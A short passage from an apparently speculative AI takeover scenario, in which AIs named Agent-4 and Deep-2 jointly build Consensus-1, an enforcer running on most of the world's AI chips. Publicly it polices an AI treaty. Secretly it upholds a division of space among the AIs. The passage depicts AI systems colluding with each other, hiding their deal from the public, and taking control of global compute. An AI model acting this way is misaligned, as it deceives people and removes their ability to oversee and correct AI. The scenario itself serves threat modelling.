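The three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. Its public job is to police a treaty that limits AI development, but it will also uphold the division of space, which only the highest levels of the American government know about. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI, and the treaty could collapse at any time.

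Agent-4 and Deep-2 build Consensus-1, the third party that Dai's last two blocs lacked. It is close to a singleton, but it does not absorb them. They keep their own goals and get fixed shares, much like the two AIs that divide 100 units 58–42 without adding their utilities. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 are never completely sure that they have built the agreement into Consensus-1's goals. If they made a mistake, they will have to challenge an AI that runs on most of the world's chips to get their shares.
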